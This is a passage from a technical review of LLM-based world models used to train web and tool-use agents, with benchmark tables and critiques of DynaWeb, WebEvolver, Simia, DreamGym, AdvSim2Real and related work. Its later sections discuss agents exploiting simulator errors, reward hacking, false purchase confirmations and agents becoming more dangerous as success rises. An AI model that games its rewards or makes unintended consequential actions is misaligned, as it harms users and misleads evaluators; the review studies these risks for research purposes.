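The simplest way to limit these errors is to keep simulated sessions short and start them from real pages. DynaWeb's sessions last at most five steps, and many start partway through a recorded task so that the agent also practises the task's later stages. The WebShop experiment gives stronger evidence for starting from real pages. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the consistency ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 56% to nearly 100%. This suggests that products invented by the simulation caused most of the shortfall. Developers could collect real search results from a live site without risking a purchase.

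A world model can also read the whole session. In the lamp example, the history would contain the click on "+", and a good model could infer that the cart should hold two lamps. The agent's actions remain a reliable record even when the simulated pages are wrong. WebEvolver's model keeps every action but only the latest page. No experiment described here isolates the effect of full history on free-running web sessions. The WebShop models read the full history and had ratios of only 0.67 and 0.76.

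Retrieval gives the model outside information about the site or program. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on computer tasks. The models picked the correct next page from two options in 77% to 86% of cases, but only 50% to 65% of their complete plans matched the standard procedure. With retrieved tutorials, 85% to 95% of the plans matched.

These figures exaggerate the problem with long simulations and probably the benefit of tutorials. Guessing between two pages is right half the time, whereas a complete plan can fail in many ways. The second test also used only 40 samples, and it required a list of actions, so the models didn't have to continue from their own predicted pages. The standard procedures came from tutorials, so retrieval could supply much of the answer.

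Mei and colleagues also let agents compare simulated futures before acting. Without tutorials, agents gained nothing from looking more than two steps ahead. With tutorials, looking about three steps ahead worked best. Mei and colleagues attribute the difference to prediction errors, but *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* casts doubt on this explanation. With tutorials, an agent based on Qwen3-VL-32B completed 57.4% of tasks without any predictions and 51.5% to 54.0% with predicted futures. When it was given real screenshots of the next one to three steps instead, it completed 57.5% to 58.0%. If even perfect predictions barely help, an agent's success rate is a poor measure of how quickly a world model drifts. Tutorials clearly help agents, but the evidence that they keep a long simulation accurate is weaker.

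Trace2Env, a system by Long and colleagues, stores the simulated state separately from the text of the session to avoid losing earlier changes. It first turns recorded sessions into a reference book of rules and examples. During a simulation, a language model uses this book to propose a response and a list of changes to the stored state. A program checks the changes against the rules before saving them. After a click on "+", the state would record two lamps, and the model could use that record when writing the checkout page.

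Actions chosen in Trace2Env remained valid more often in the executed environment than actions chosen in a simulator with an ordinary prompt. These long-session tests used ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, while the tests on web pages and a shopping service covered one step at a time. Stored state also can't correct a change that the model gets wrong. If the model wrongly records one lamp, every later page may show the same wrong quantity. Liu and colleagues, whose EnvSimBench showed how often models make such mistakes, call this kind of failure "silent state drift".

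### Training on the model's own mistakes

Developers can also train a world model to recover from its errors. Edwardsson (2026), in *WorldTUI*, built a 360-million-parameter model that imitates a computer terminal. It has no file system and predicts how the screen changes after each key press. After ordinary training on recorded sessions, a mistake in a filename would spread through the rest of a session. Edwardsson then added a further kind of training:

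1. Choose a point in a recorded session, usually near a command that produces output.
2. Let the model predict the next one to four events.
3. Compare its screen with the recorded screen.
4. If the difference is small, create a training example in which the next update turns the model's faulty screen into the correct one.
5. Continue training on the corrected screen and a few of the real events that follow.

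Edwardsson repeated this three times with mistakes from the latest version of the model. A correction could introduce only words that had appeared on an earlier real screen or that the user had typed. Otherwise, the model would learn to make up filenames it had no way of knowing. On a shopping site, the same rule would let a model restore a quantity the agent had typed, but not a delivery date that no page had shown.

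The model's score on Edwardsson's own test rose from 24 to 38 out of 47. Edwardsson also added other training data, so we don't know how much of the gain came from learning to correct mistakes. The robot experiment is clearer evidence for training on a model's own predictions, though a robot's movements are very different from a web page.

WorldTUI learns to repair the screen at the next key press, but in a simulated shop that can be too late. If the cart shows the wrong quantity and the agent's next click is "Place order", the simulator produces an order for the wrong quantity before it corrects the cart.

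### Why commit steps are exposed

A commit step, such as placing an order, usually comes late in a task, so it depends on several earlier entries. A mistake in the product, quantity, address or payment method can make the simulated order wrong, even if the model correctly predicts the effect of clicking "Place order".

Many online shops show an order summary before payment, so an agent can check its order. In a simulation, the world model generates that summary. If the agent added two lamps to the cart and the summary lists only one, the agent can't tell from the summary alone whether it or the model made the mistake.

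Short simulations reduce these errors but may end before the agent makes a purchase. A session that starts on a shop's home page could easily reach DynaWeb's limit of five steps or WebEvolver's limit of seven before the agent enters an address. Developers can start from a recorded checkout page instead, but the bans on payments and logins during data collection make such pages harder to get.

The agent could also search and fill its cart on the real site, then switch to the simulation before it places the order. The product, price and quantity would then be real, and a five-step simulation could cover the purchase and a visit to the order history. But the model would still have to predict whether the shop accepts the payment.

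## What agents learn from simulated trajectories

Simulated sessions can contain errors and still be useful if agents trained on them do better in executed environments. Developers use the sessions in two ways. In offline synthesis, an agent attempts tasks in the world model, a judge model discards the poor attempts, and a language model learns to imitate the rest. In reinforcement learning, the agent practises inside the simulator, and training updates its policy after each batch of attempts based on their scores.

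A simulated website can falsely confirm an order, and that error can get into the training data in both offline training and reinforcement learning. In offline training, it stays one bad example among thousands, and developers can search for it before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the agent can learn to trigger the false confirmation more often.

### Searching a tree of simulated pages

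WebSynthesis, the system from Gao and colleagues, creates its training data with a tree search, which tries several actions from a page and then follows the most promising. On a real site, an irreversible action would stop the search from returning to an earlier page, as Gao and colleagues note in the version published in 2026. In the simulation, the earlier page is stored text. The search repeats four steps:

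1. Move down the tree from the first page, choosing the action with the highest score $U_C$ at each branch.
2. At the end of that path, have the agent propose at least three different actions, and have the world model predict the page after each.
3. Have GPT-4 rate each result for its progress towards the goal.
4. Update the ratings of the earlier actions on the path with a weighted average of the new ones.

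The score is

$$U_C = v_C + \epsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_P}{n_C}}$$

where $v_C$ is the action's current rating, $n_C$ is how often the search has tried it, and $n_P$ is how often the search has visited the point before it. The second term favours neglected actions, and $\epsilon$ sets how strongly.

The finished tree supplies two kinds of training example. A "valuable" trajectory follows the path from the first page to a highly rated one. A "rollback" trajectory starts with a failed action, goes back, and continues with a better one. Going back doesn't cancel an order, so an agent that copied this pattern at a checkout could buy the same thing twice. Developers could avoid this by discarding rollback trajectories that go back past an irreversible step, such as placing an order.

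Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 4,000 of these examples, after a warm-up on about 15,000 exercises in describing pages, explaining their elements and predicting changes, all based on random exploration of WebArena's sites. They report that the agent completed 14.9% of tasks in a subset of WebArena, compared with 11.2% for a model trained on 7,400 trajectories from WebArena itself. Only the first model had the warm-up, so their ablation gives the fairer comparison.

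| Trajectories used for training | Success without the warm-up | Success with the warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| 7,400 from WebArena's sites | 11.2% | 14.9% |
| 20,000 from agents following tutorials | 9.7% | 11.9% |
| 4,000 simulated | 9.7% | 14.9% |

With equal preparation, the simulated data and the larger WebArena collection tie, but without the warm-up, the WebArena collection is slightly ahead. The differences are small in absolute terms. The scores are consistent with a test of 134 tasks, on which 14.9% is 20 tasks and 11.2% is 15. Matching the WebArena collection with about half as many trajectories is still a good result for simulation. The 2026 version reports that agents trained only on synthesized trajectories beat those trained on real-world data on three benchmarks, two of which use live websites.

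Valuable trajectories and rollbacks both contributed to the score. Without the warm-up, the agent completed 6.0% of tasks when it learned only from valuable trajectories and 1.5% when it learned only from rollbacks. Learning only from rollbacks made it go back too readily.

### Training the agent and the world model in turn

WebEvolver starts with real websites and brings in the simulator once progress there stops. Fang and colleagues use Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the judge and the starting point for the world model:

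1. The agent attempts 1,516 tasks on live sites, and the judge keeps the attempts it considers successful.
2. The agent trains on those attempts. The world model trains on the page changes they contain.
3. The improved agent attempts the tasks again, and both models train on the larger collection.
4. The agent attempts the tasks that it failed on the live sites inside the world model, for up to seven steps each.
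5. The judge filters these simulated attempts, and the original Llama model trains on the real and simulated successes together.

Combining steps 2 and 4 is risky because the world model has learned only from successful sessions but now simulates tasks that the agent failed in reality. Some of the new successes may reflect better decisions, but others may occur because the simulator leaves out the obstacle that stopped the agent on the real site.

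On 473 tasks from WebVoyager, a test on live websites, the first round of practice on real websites raised the agent's success rate from 33.0% to 38.7%. Two more rounds brought no further improvement. Adding the simulated sessions raised the rate to 42.5%, while synthetic sessions generated without a world model gave 39.0%, so the predicted pages seem to have helped.

The gain is uneven, however. The scores for individual sites imply that WebEvolver completed 18 more tasks than the agent did after its first round, 14 of them on the Cambridge Dictionary site. An agent can learn to look up words without practising a commit step. On GitHub, WebEvolver completed five fewer tasks. On a second test, Mind2Web-Live, the score rose from 18.9% for the untrained model to 22.6%, or from 10 to 12 of 53 tasks.

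### WebWorld's 8,000 trajectories

A simulator invents the flights and products on its pages, so a specific request may have no match there. Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem by writing the final task after the agent has acted:

1. Take a concrete task, such as booking a flight to London on 15 March, and remove the details, leaving only a flight to some place on some date.
2. Let the agent pursue this vague goal inside WebWorld.
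3. Have a language model write a concrete task that fits what the agent did.
4. Have the agent attempt that task, and keep the session if it succeeds.

Rewriting the task in step 3 can hide mistakes. If the agent accidentally puts two lamps in its basket, the new task may be to buy two lamps, which turns the accident into a correct demonstration. An agent trained on such examples can learn how to buy two lamps, but not how to notice that it has one too many.

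Xiao and colleagues trained agents on 8,000 of these sessions and tested them on WebArena and on MiniWob++, a set of short exercises on simple practice pages.

| Agent | MiniWob++ success | WebArena success | Average steps on WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4% | 9.8% | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 59.3% | 20.7% | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.9% | 15.1% | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 63.2% | 24.3% | 17.1 |
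| GPT-4o | 64.3% | 26.6% | 12.0 |

The improvement is probably real, but the 8-billion-parameter model's published overall starting score on WebArena looks too low. Before training, the model scored 17.1% on e-commerce, 9.4% on GitLab, 5.0% on the forum and 18.2% on the remaining tasks. The average, weighted by the number of WebArena tasks of each kind, is about 14%, which would cut the gain from 11 points to about 7. For the larger model, the same calculation roughly matches the published figures, so its 9-point gain is the safer estimate.

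The smaller agent improved by 3.6 points on e-commerce tasks and the larger by 8.6. Both gained much more on GitLab and the forum. The comparison is only with untrained models, so it doesn't show whether training on 8,000 real sessions would have helped the agents more or less.

### Simia: one model writes the whole session

In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) use general reasoning models as simulators without training them on recorded transitions. Their system, Simia, mostly simulates software tools, such as an airline's booking functions, rather than web pages.

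For offline synthesis, a language model first checks a set of example sessions for completeness, logic and format. GPT-5 or o4-mini then receives one example, the tool descriptions and the rules an agent must follow. In a single output, it writes a new session, including the customer's requests, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the tools' replies. A program then repairs faulty formatting and removes sessions that call nonexistent tools. The program doesn't compare the replies with stored bookings, so a refund can appear to succeed for a ticket that the airline's rules make nonrefundable.

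During reinforcement learning, o4-mini simulates the tools' replies one at a time as the agent acts. When the session ends, o4-mini also judges whether the agent completed the task and gives it a reward of 1 if it did or 0 if it didn't. The table shows success rates after each kind of training. "Examples only" means training on only the original example sessions.

| Agent and test | Untrained | Examples only | Simulated sessions | Simulated sessions, then reinforcement learning |
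|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, τ²-Bench | 23.8% | 35.7% | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, τ²-Bench | 14.7% | 30.4% | 40.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OfficeBench | 19.2% | 25.9% | 42.6% | 49.6% |

A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the simulated sessions scored 58.9% on τ²-Bench, compared with 54.2% for GPT-4o and 56.3% for xLAM-2-70B, a larger open model built for tool use. Much of the gain could come from imitating stronger agents, whatever the quality of the simulated replies, because the decisions in the training sessions were written by GPT-5 and o4-mini, which score 67.6% and 63.2% on the test. Li and colleagues also turned about 5,000 examples into 90,000 sessions for τ²-Bench, giving the agents 18 times as much data. The comparisons therefore don't show that training with simulated tools is more effective than training with working ones.

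On web tasks, the simulated sessions helped less. Qwen3-8B scored 68.6 on WebShop after training on the examples alone and 67.3 after training on the simulated sessions. On Mind2Web, its score rose from 22 to 25.

### DreamGym: comparing attempts at the same task

DreamGym, presented in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, runs the agent's reinforcement learning on simulated pages. It can use a standard method called GRPO, in which the agent makes several attempts at one task and training compares their rewards:

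$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\hat{A}_i$ determines how much training encourages or discourages that attempt's actions. If one of four attempts succeeds, its $\hat{A}_i$ is +1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each. If all four succeed, every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. A simulator that confirms every order therefore wouldn't teach the agent to check the card first.

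The training loop works as follows:

1. The simulator receives the task, the session so far, the agent's latest action and several similar transitions retrieved from a store of past experience.
2. It reasons about the action, then predicts the next state and a reward. The reward is 1 only at the end of a successful session.
3. GRPO or a similar method updates the agent, and the new sessions join the store.
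4. The simulator writes harder variations of tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

Choosing tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails is efficient, but it could exclude the tasks that the simulator gets most wrong. If a simulated checkout always ended in a false confirmation, the agent would seem to have mastered it, so the task would not be chosen for practice.

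On WebArena, DreamGym beat all the methods it was compared with by more than 30%. In environments that already support reinforcement learning, agents trained only on its synthetic interactions matched agents trained in the environments themselves with two standard methods, GRPO and PPO. The simulator still depends on real data, since it learned from about 14,000 recordings of the benchmark environments, by Xiao and colleagues' count. The result therefore shows that stored experience can replace much new interaction in a familiar environment, but it is little evidence of how well the simulator would work for an online shop it was not trained on.

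Agents can also train in DreamGym before training in the real environment. Those that did performed over 40% better than agents trained only in the real environment, with less than 10% of the real data. The later training gives the agent a chance to unlearn the simulator's mistakes, but practicing real purchases would need a copy of the shop that developers can reset.

### DynaWeb: half simulated, half expert

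Ding and colleagues start with an 8-billion-parameter agent that has already learned from recorded web sessions. DynaWeb then trains it in a loop:

1. Generate short simulated sessions from recorded pages, and score each 0 or 1.
2. Replace a random half of the simulated trajectories with expert recordings.
3. Compare the scores within each group and update the agent's policy.

The update, called GSPO, treats each session as a unit. It measures how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to produce the agent's complete output in that session:

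$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $y$ is everything the agent wrote, both reasoning and actions, and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. Training raises $s$ for sessions that score above the group's average and lowers it for the others, with a limit on the size of the change. Every action in a session gets the same credit. If an agent clicks "Place order" without reading the delivery address and the session scores 1, training encourages that click as much as the useful steps before it.

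| Agent | WebArena | WebVoyager, average of the 13 sites tested |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 15.8% | 28.5% |
| World model used only to compare actions before each step | 22.4% | 25.1% |
| WebRL, trained on sessions from the websites | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| DynaWeb | 31.0% | 35.4% |

DynaWeb outperforms WebRL, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training in simulation rather than through real interaction, because the systems use different training methods and DynaWeb also learned from expert recordings.

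An ablation varied the share of real trajectories in the training data. Agents trained only on simulated trajectories tended to do worse than the starting agent. Agents trained on about 40% real trajectories clearly did better than the starting agent, and increasing the share further brought progressively smaller gains. Ding and colleagues conclude that real sessions correct the world model's biases. These sessions, which came from experts, may also help simply as good demonstrations, since the update would strongly reinforce an expert success in a group of simulated failures. Training on the expert sessions alone, with the same update, would show how much of the gain comes from simulation.

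### Qwen-AgentWorld: simulated search against live search

*Qwen-AgentWorld* provides the most direct comparison between training on simulated search and training on live search. The Qwen team trained two copies of the same 35-billion-parameter agent to fill in tables with facts found through web search. One copy used a live search engine. The other used a simulated engine that returned results about invented worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 made-up records. On WideSearch, a test with real searches, the agent scored 34.0 before this training for the accuracy and completeness of individual table cells. Over the first 60 training steps, the copy trained on live search reached 45.6 and the copy trained in simulation reached 50.3.

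The simulator seems to have helped by making practice harder. The team told it to leave complete answers out of its search summaries, so the agent had to open the pages, and it went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0. The agent trained on real summaries, which often contained enough information, dropped to 1.5. The simulator also invented facts, which prevented the agent from answering from memory. Neither feature requires the simulator to predict real pages accurately. Developers could get part of the same benefit by shortening a live search engine's summaries.

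This kind of control also improved results when agents practised with software tools. Each controlled simulation received the starting state, a summary of hidden facts such as permissions and database contents, and instructions to produce particular errors or incomplete replies. On Tool Decathlon, which spans 32 applications, ordinary simulation lowered the agent's success rate from 32.4% to 31.5%, while controlled simulation raised it to 36.1%. On MCPMark, a set of 127 multi-step tasks, the rate rose from 21.5% to 24.6% with ordinary simulation and to 33.8% with controlled simulation.

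The two possible causes are better information about the hidden state and deliberately harder replies, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Better information would matter more for purchases, because a simulator that has a record of the card's expiry can refuse the payment for the right reason. But the agent barely improved on MCPMark's browser tasks. In the Playwright group, it failed every task before and after training. In the WebArena group, its success rate rose from 33.3% to 38.1%, which is consistent with one extra success in 21 tasks.

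A third experiment used 4,000 simulated environments modelled on OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent platform for work such as sorting email and managing files. The agent's scores on two related tests rose from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the scores barely changed (66.7 and 47.8). This agrees with DynaWeb's finding that a trained world model makes a better practice environment than an untrained one. The Qwen team also reports that results get worse when the simulator lacks a detailed starting state.

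The team also trained an agent to predict environment responses, then tested it without any practice in simulated sessions. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%, and its WideSearch score rose from 33.4 to 46.2. The accuracy of its predictions during terminal work also rose, from 69.9% to 78.3%. The team attributes the improvement to better predictions. But Che and colleagues found that random rewards produced much of a similar gain in a text game, so testing this explanation requires a control with scrambled or random rewards.

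### Which scores could reveal a careless purchase

These tests differ greatly in how often the agent can do lasting harm and in whether anyone would notice.

| Test | Consequential actions in the tasks | How the test decides success | Does an unintended action lower the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWob++ | None, as the pages are exercises | Checks built into each exercise | Only if it spoils the exercise |
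| WebVoyager and Mind2Web-Live, as Fang and colleagues ran them | Few, as most tasks look up information | GPT-4o reads the session | Only if the judge notices and objects |
| WideSearch | None | Comparison of the table's contents | No |
| WebArena | Some, such as forum posts and project changes | Final answer or address, or a program that looks for the expected change | Only if the check covers it |
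| Tool Decathlon and MCPMark | Some, such as changes to files and databases | Programs that check the result | Only if the program inspects the affected data |
| τ²-Bench | Many, such as cancellations and refunds | Comparison of the final database with the correct one | Yes, if it changes the database |

Gao and colleagues describe success in their tests as a match between the agent's final output and the correct text or address. An agent could pass by finding the right order number even if it had accidentally cancelled a different order. WebArena's copied sites would allow a full check for such side effects.

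τ²-Bench is the best of these tests for consequential actions, and Simia's results on it are encouraging. Agents trained on simulated sessions more often left the database exactly as it should be, which they couldn't do by guessing at a confirmation message. Even so, the best Simia agent failed about 41% of the tasks. The score doesn't separate failures in which the agent did nothing from failures in which it refunded the wrong ticket. It can also miss an agent that made the right change without asking the customer first.

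An agent's success rate can therefore rise while it becomes more dangerous. Suppose two versions of an agent each attempt 100 purchases.

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 10 | 21 |
| No order | 85 | 59 |
| Wrong order | 5 | 20 |

The success rate doubles, about the same increase as Qwen3-8B's on WebArena, while the number of wrong orders quadruples. An agent that gives up less often will reach more checkouts, including some it shouldn't. Qwen3-8B took about four more steps per WebArena task after training, which is consistent with greater persistence, but the published scores don't show what it did with those steps. Counting wrong orders separately from abandoned tasks, which is possible on a copied shop, would show whether the agent also makes more wrong orders after training.

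## Simulated success checked in a real browser

In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 agent entirely inside the 14-billion-parameter version of WebWorld, then tested it on 150 form-filling tasks, both in the simulator and in a real Chromium browser. They counted wrong submissions separately from unfinished tasks. Before training, the agent succeeded in 74.89% of simulated runs and 25.56% of browser runs. After the first stage of training, it succeeded in 79.33% of simulated runs and 44.44% of browser runs.

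### Forms with buttons the agent must not press

Each task gives the agent a goal and a page with a form and all the records and rules needed to fill it in. The agent may have to work out how many whole packs to buy, find the cheapest catalogue entry that meets every condition, or follow a reference from one record to another. The forms have 8 to 13 fields, and the agent can take up to 12 actions.

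Every page also has two protected fields, "Audit checksum" and "Internal note", which must keep their original values, and two forbidden buttons, "Save draft" and "Reset all". In 38 of the tasks, the agent must review the form before submitting it.

In the simulator, WebWorld predicts each new page, and a judge model, Qwen3.8-27B, reads the session to decide whether the agent reached the goal. For the browser test, the same starting pages were converted to HTML, and Chromium produced each later page. A program then checked the result. Strict success requires a submitted form with every required value correct, both protected fields unchanged, no click on a forbidden button, and a review if the task requires one.

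During training, another model writes new practice tasks. Its reward is highest for tasks the agent completes about half the time, and zero for tasks the agent always or never completes. The agent's reward is +1 for each attempt the judge accepts and −1 for each it rejects. The first stage has three rounds, and WebWorld and the judge stay the same throughout.

### Separating the simulator's errors from the judge's

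The same judge also graded the browser sessions, which makes it possible to see how much of the gap comes from the judge. Each figure in the table covers about 450 runs, three per task.

| Agent | Accepted by the judge in the simulator | Accepted by the judge in the browser | Strict success in the browser | Successful only in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.9% | 31.1% | 25.6% | 51.8% |
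| After round 1 | 78.0% | 38.9% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| After round 2 | 77.1% | 48.7% | 43.6% | 35.6% |
| After round 3 | 79.3% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 36.4% |

Liu and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as an agent's score in simulation minus its score in reality, using the same measure for both. Measured by the judge's verdict, the gap fell from 43.8 points before training to 29.5 after. The judge's leniency in the browser accounts for another 5.6 points before training and 5.3 after. The judge accepted 7.5% to 10.4% of the browser runs that failed the strict check and never rejected a run that passed.

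Most of the gap therefore arises when WebWorld replaces the browser. But wrong page predictions don't account for all 29.5 points, because the two tests also differ in how they parse the agent's commands and present pages to it. The judge may also make more mistakes on simulated sessions than on browser sessions, and the study has no way to check this.

### Three causes of false success

WebWorld accepts some commands that a browser can't carry out. Most often, the agent added `press_enter` in the wrong place when filling in a field. It issued at least one invalid command in 132 of 450 browser runs before training and in 67 after. These commands seem to explain little of the drop in scores in the browser, although Hashmi and colleagues give them as the reason. In their own breakdown, a rejected command was the sole cause of failure in at most 2.9% of runs. Rejected commands may have contributed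 to other failures, since each one still uses up one of the 12 actions.

WebWorld can also display a value that the agent never entered. Suppose the agent fills in seven of eight fields, but the next simulated page shows all eight filled in. The judge accepts the form because it looks complete, but in a real browser the eighth field would still be empty. The error is in the simulated page, so even a better judge reading that page could easily miss it.

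The third cause is the judge's arithmetic. In one training task, the correct answer was 21,042, and the judge accepted submissions of 10,102 and 8,862. In another, it accepted all six attempts although none had the correct total, 446.04. The wrong numbers were visible to the judge in the second task, so the simulator didn't cause the error. The judge could also be too strict. During training it received only the first 1,500 characters of each later page, which cut off fields the agent had filled in during some of the rejected attempts. The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how common either error is.

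In the browser, wrong values were by far the most common reason for failure.

| Outcome in the browser | Before training | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct form submitted | 25.6% | 44.4% |
| Form submitted with a wrong value | 58.0% | 50.7% |
| No form submitted | 16.2% | 2.0% |
| Failed only because of a rejected command | 0.2% | 2.9% |

Training taught the agent to finish its tasks without making it submit more wrong forms, but half of its runs still ended with a wrong form. In a shop, many of those would be orders for the wrong item or quantity. The breakdown doesn't separately count mistakes involving forbidden buttons or protected fields, so it doesn't show whether training made them rarer.

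The average also includes some tasks on which simulated success did not predict success in the browser. In the kind of task closest to ordinary shopping, the agent had to find the cheapest option that met every condition. The judge accepted 40% to 58% of its simulated attempts, depending on the training round, but in the browser the agent failed all 60 attempts in every round.

### A large gap that shrank during training

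Training in WebWorld raised the agent's score by 4.4 points in the simulator and 18.9 points in the browser. If the agent had mainly learned to exploit WebWorld's errors, its simulated score should have risen more than its browser score. The share of runs that succeeded only in the simulator was highest before this training, so most of the gap between the two scores comes from errors that benefit any agent, even one that has never trained in the simulator.

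Parts of the training method may have kept the agent from exploiting flaws in the simulator. As in DreamGym, the agent learns nothing from a task when all its attempts earn the same reward, so it can't learn a bad habit from a simulated form that accepts anything. The method also penalises the agent for moving too far from the original model, and training was fairly short, at three rounds. Longer training with a weaker penalty might give different results. All the results come from a single training run, which the researchers tested three times.

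The second stage trains the agent to resist misleading notices planted on simulated pages. It raised judged success on ordinary tasks to 81.33%. Hashmi and colleagues didn't test the resulting agents in a real browser, so we don't know whether the narrowing continued or reversed.

The browser test is also limited. It checks what the agent submitted, but no shop or bank processes the form, so an agent could pass every task without having to deal with a refused payment.

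### Over-optimistic predictions

Xiao and colleagues call WebWorld's tendency to predict outcomes that suit the agent's action "sycophancy". They warn that it could hinder the training of robust agents, but they don't measure how often it happens. The browser test gives a rough idea of its frequency. Both before and after training, more than 20 runs succeeded only in the simulator for every run that succeeded only in the browser. A simulator that erred equally often in both directions would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result, although the judge's leniency and the accepted invalid commands also contribute to it.

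Simulated users can also be too accommodating. In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues describe a comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 real participants on 165 tasks. Many of the simulated users were excessively polite and forgiving, which made the tasks easier for the agent.

Simulators don't always overestimate agents' success, though. The simulated WebShop underestimated it on average, and some models in EnvSimBench rejected actions that the real tools accepted. Developers need to measure whether each simulator overestimates or underestimates success.

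### Evidence that agents exploit simulators

An optimistic simulator rewards some mistakes. Exploitation goes further, because training makes the agent depend more and more on those mistakes. The clearest case involving a language model is in *LOGIGEN* (2026), where a customer service agent works with a real database while a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, plays the customer. *LOGIGEN* compares training with the customer's temperature set to 0.1, for predictable replies, and to 1.0, for more varied ones.

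The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards sooner, but its performance on τ²-Bench got worse, while that of the agent trained with the varied customer did not. A program calculated the rewards from the database, so a lenient judge can't explain the difference. The agent had adapted to the simulated customer, perhaps by learning to use particular phrasings that prompted extra hints.

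Raising the temperature also kept Ha and Schmidhuber's game-playing policy from exploiting its world model. A higher temperature suits simulated customers better than simulated shops, because real people word the same request in many ways.

No study described here has found a web agent learning to produce false confirmations. The closest parallel comes from robotics. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* trained several simulators on 10,000 recorded steps, none of which contained a fall. The simulators predicted unseen recordings accurately, but policies trained inside them fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes and in all 80 episodes in a physics program. The policies' simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original developers' policy.

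A web world model trained mostly on successful orders has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues call the wider problem "hallucination drift", in which an agent reaches situations the simulator wasn't trained on and the simulator's responses stop resembling any real environment. They say this failure recurs in this kind of training and consider it unsolved for simulators that write free-form text.

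Two studies report no sign of exploitation, but neither tested for false confirmations. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that training rewards and validation scores rose together, "without signs of reward hacking or instability". Its simulator writes new tasks for the agent and doesn't predict the results of the agent's actions. The reward compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, so the agent can't raise its reward by getting the simulator to produce a favourable page.

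*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested whether an agent's model could predict how its simulator would score plans. In each of 441 pairs of plans, the simulator had given a positive score to only one, and the model couldn't reliably pick the higher-scoring plan. This is evidence against deliberate exploitation, but training can reinforce a habit that works even if the model can't explain why. For example, an agent could learn to click "Place order" twice without being able to explain how the simulator responds.

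### Real data and penalties for uncertainty

Mixing real sessions into training is the best-tested defence for web agents. It helped DynaWeb's agents, although the real sessions were expert recordings and may have helped simply as good examples. Real sessions also can't correct a false confirmation in a situation they don't include.

Another approach lowers the reward when the simulator seems unsure. In its simplest form,

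$$r' = r - \lambda u$$

where $r$ is the original reward, $u$ measures uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) uses a penalty of this kind for robot policies trained on generated video, because a policy might find videos that look right but break the laws of motion and fool the judge. It bases the penalty on the judge's verdicts, since ordinary measures of video quality often have little to do with whether the task succeeded.

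*HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate model to score each simulated session for signs of hallucination, and gives suspicious sessions less weight. It beat the methods it was compared with on LIBERO, a set of robot tasks. The scoring model checks for hand-picked signs, such as inconsistent depth in an image, and may miss other errors. For a shopping site, a similar model could check whether the basket total equals the sum of the item prices.

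These methods work only when the simulator's errors come with measurable uncertainty. Suppose developers generate the page after "Place order" 100 times and measure $u$ as the share of pages that disagree with the majority. If 97 of those pages wrongly confirm an order placed with an expired card, $u$ is 0.03, and with $\lambda = 1$ a false success still receives a reward of 0.97. Using several simulators, as Janner and colleagues did for control tasks, helps little if all of them were trained on recordings without expired cards. The penalty can also discourage good behaviour. When no page shows the account balance, an accurate simulator should generate both successful and failed payments, and the agent would learn from the penalty to avoid paying.

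### Retraining the simulator

Developers can instead collect new data as the agent changes and retrain the simulator on it. Dann and colleagues demonstrate this in a simple navigation task, where strong wind pushes the agent downwards in front of and inside a narrow passage. A simulator trained on random movements predicted the wind badly. They used a second model to find the errors and concentrated further training on the passage, after which the simulator predicted the wind accurately.

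*WoVR* (2026) updates the simulator together with a robot's policy for the same reason. In one example, the simulator shows the robot grasping an object when the real robot fails to. WebEvolver also retrains its web simulator, but its successful sessions probably contain few of the refusals the simulator needs.

Retraining the simulator makes an agent's progress harder to measure, because a developer can't tell from simulated scores alone whether the agent improved or the simulator became easier. Hashmi and colleagues kept WebWorld fixed so that they could compare every version of the agent in the same simulator.

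### Rewards that a program calculates

Checking the result with a program removes the judge's errors. In *LOGIGEN*, the database enforces the business rules. It rejects invalid changes with an error message and makes automatic changes, such as reducing the stock after an order. A task counts as successful only if the final database matches the target, ignoring details such as timestamps.

The program also measures progress after every turn, as

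$$P_t = 1 - \frac{\min(D_t, D_0)}{D_0}$$

where $D_0$ is the number of differences between the starting database and the target, and $D_t$ is the number that remain. (The original adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose a task requires two new records. After the agent adds the first, $P_t$ is 0.5. If it then alters an unrelated record by mistake, $P_t$ drops to 0, because the database now has a wrong record and lacks the original. The agent can repair the damage and finish the task, but training still lowers the credit for the harmful turn by 0.5.

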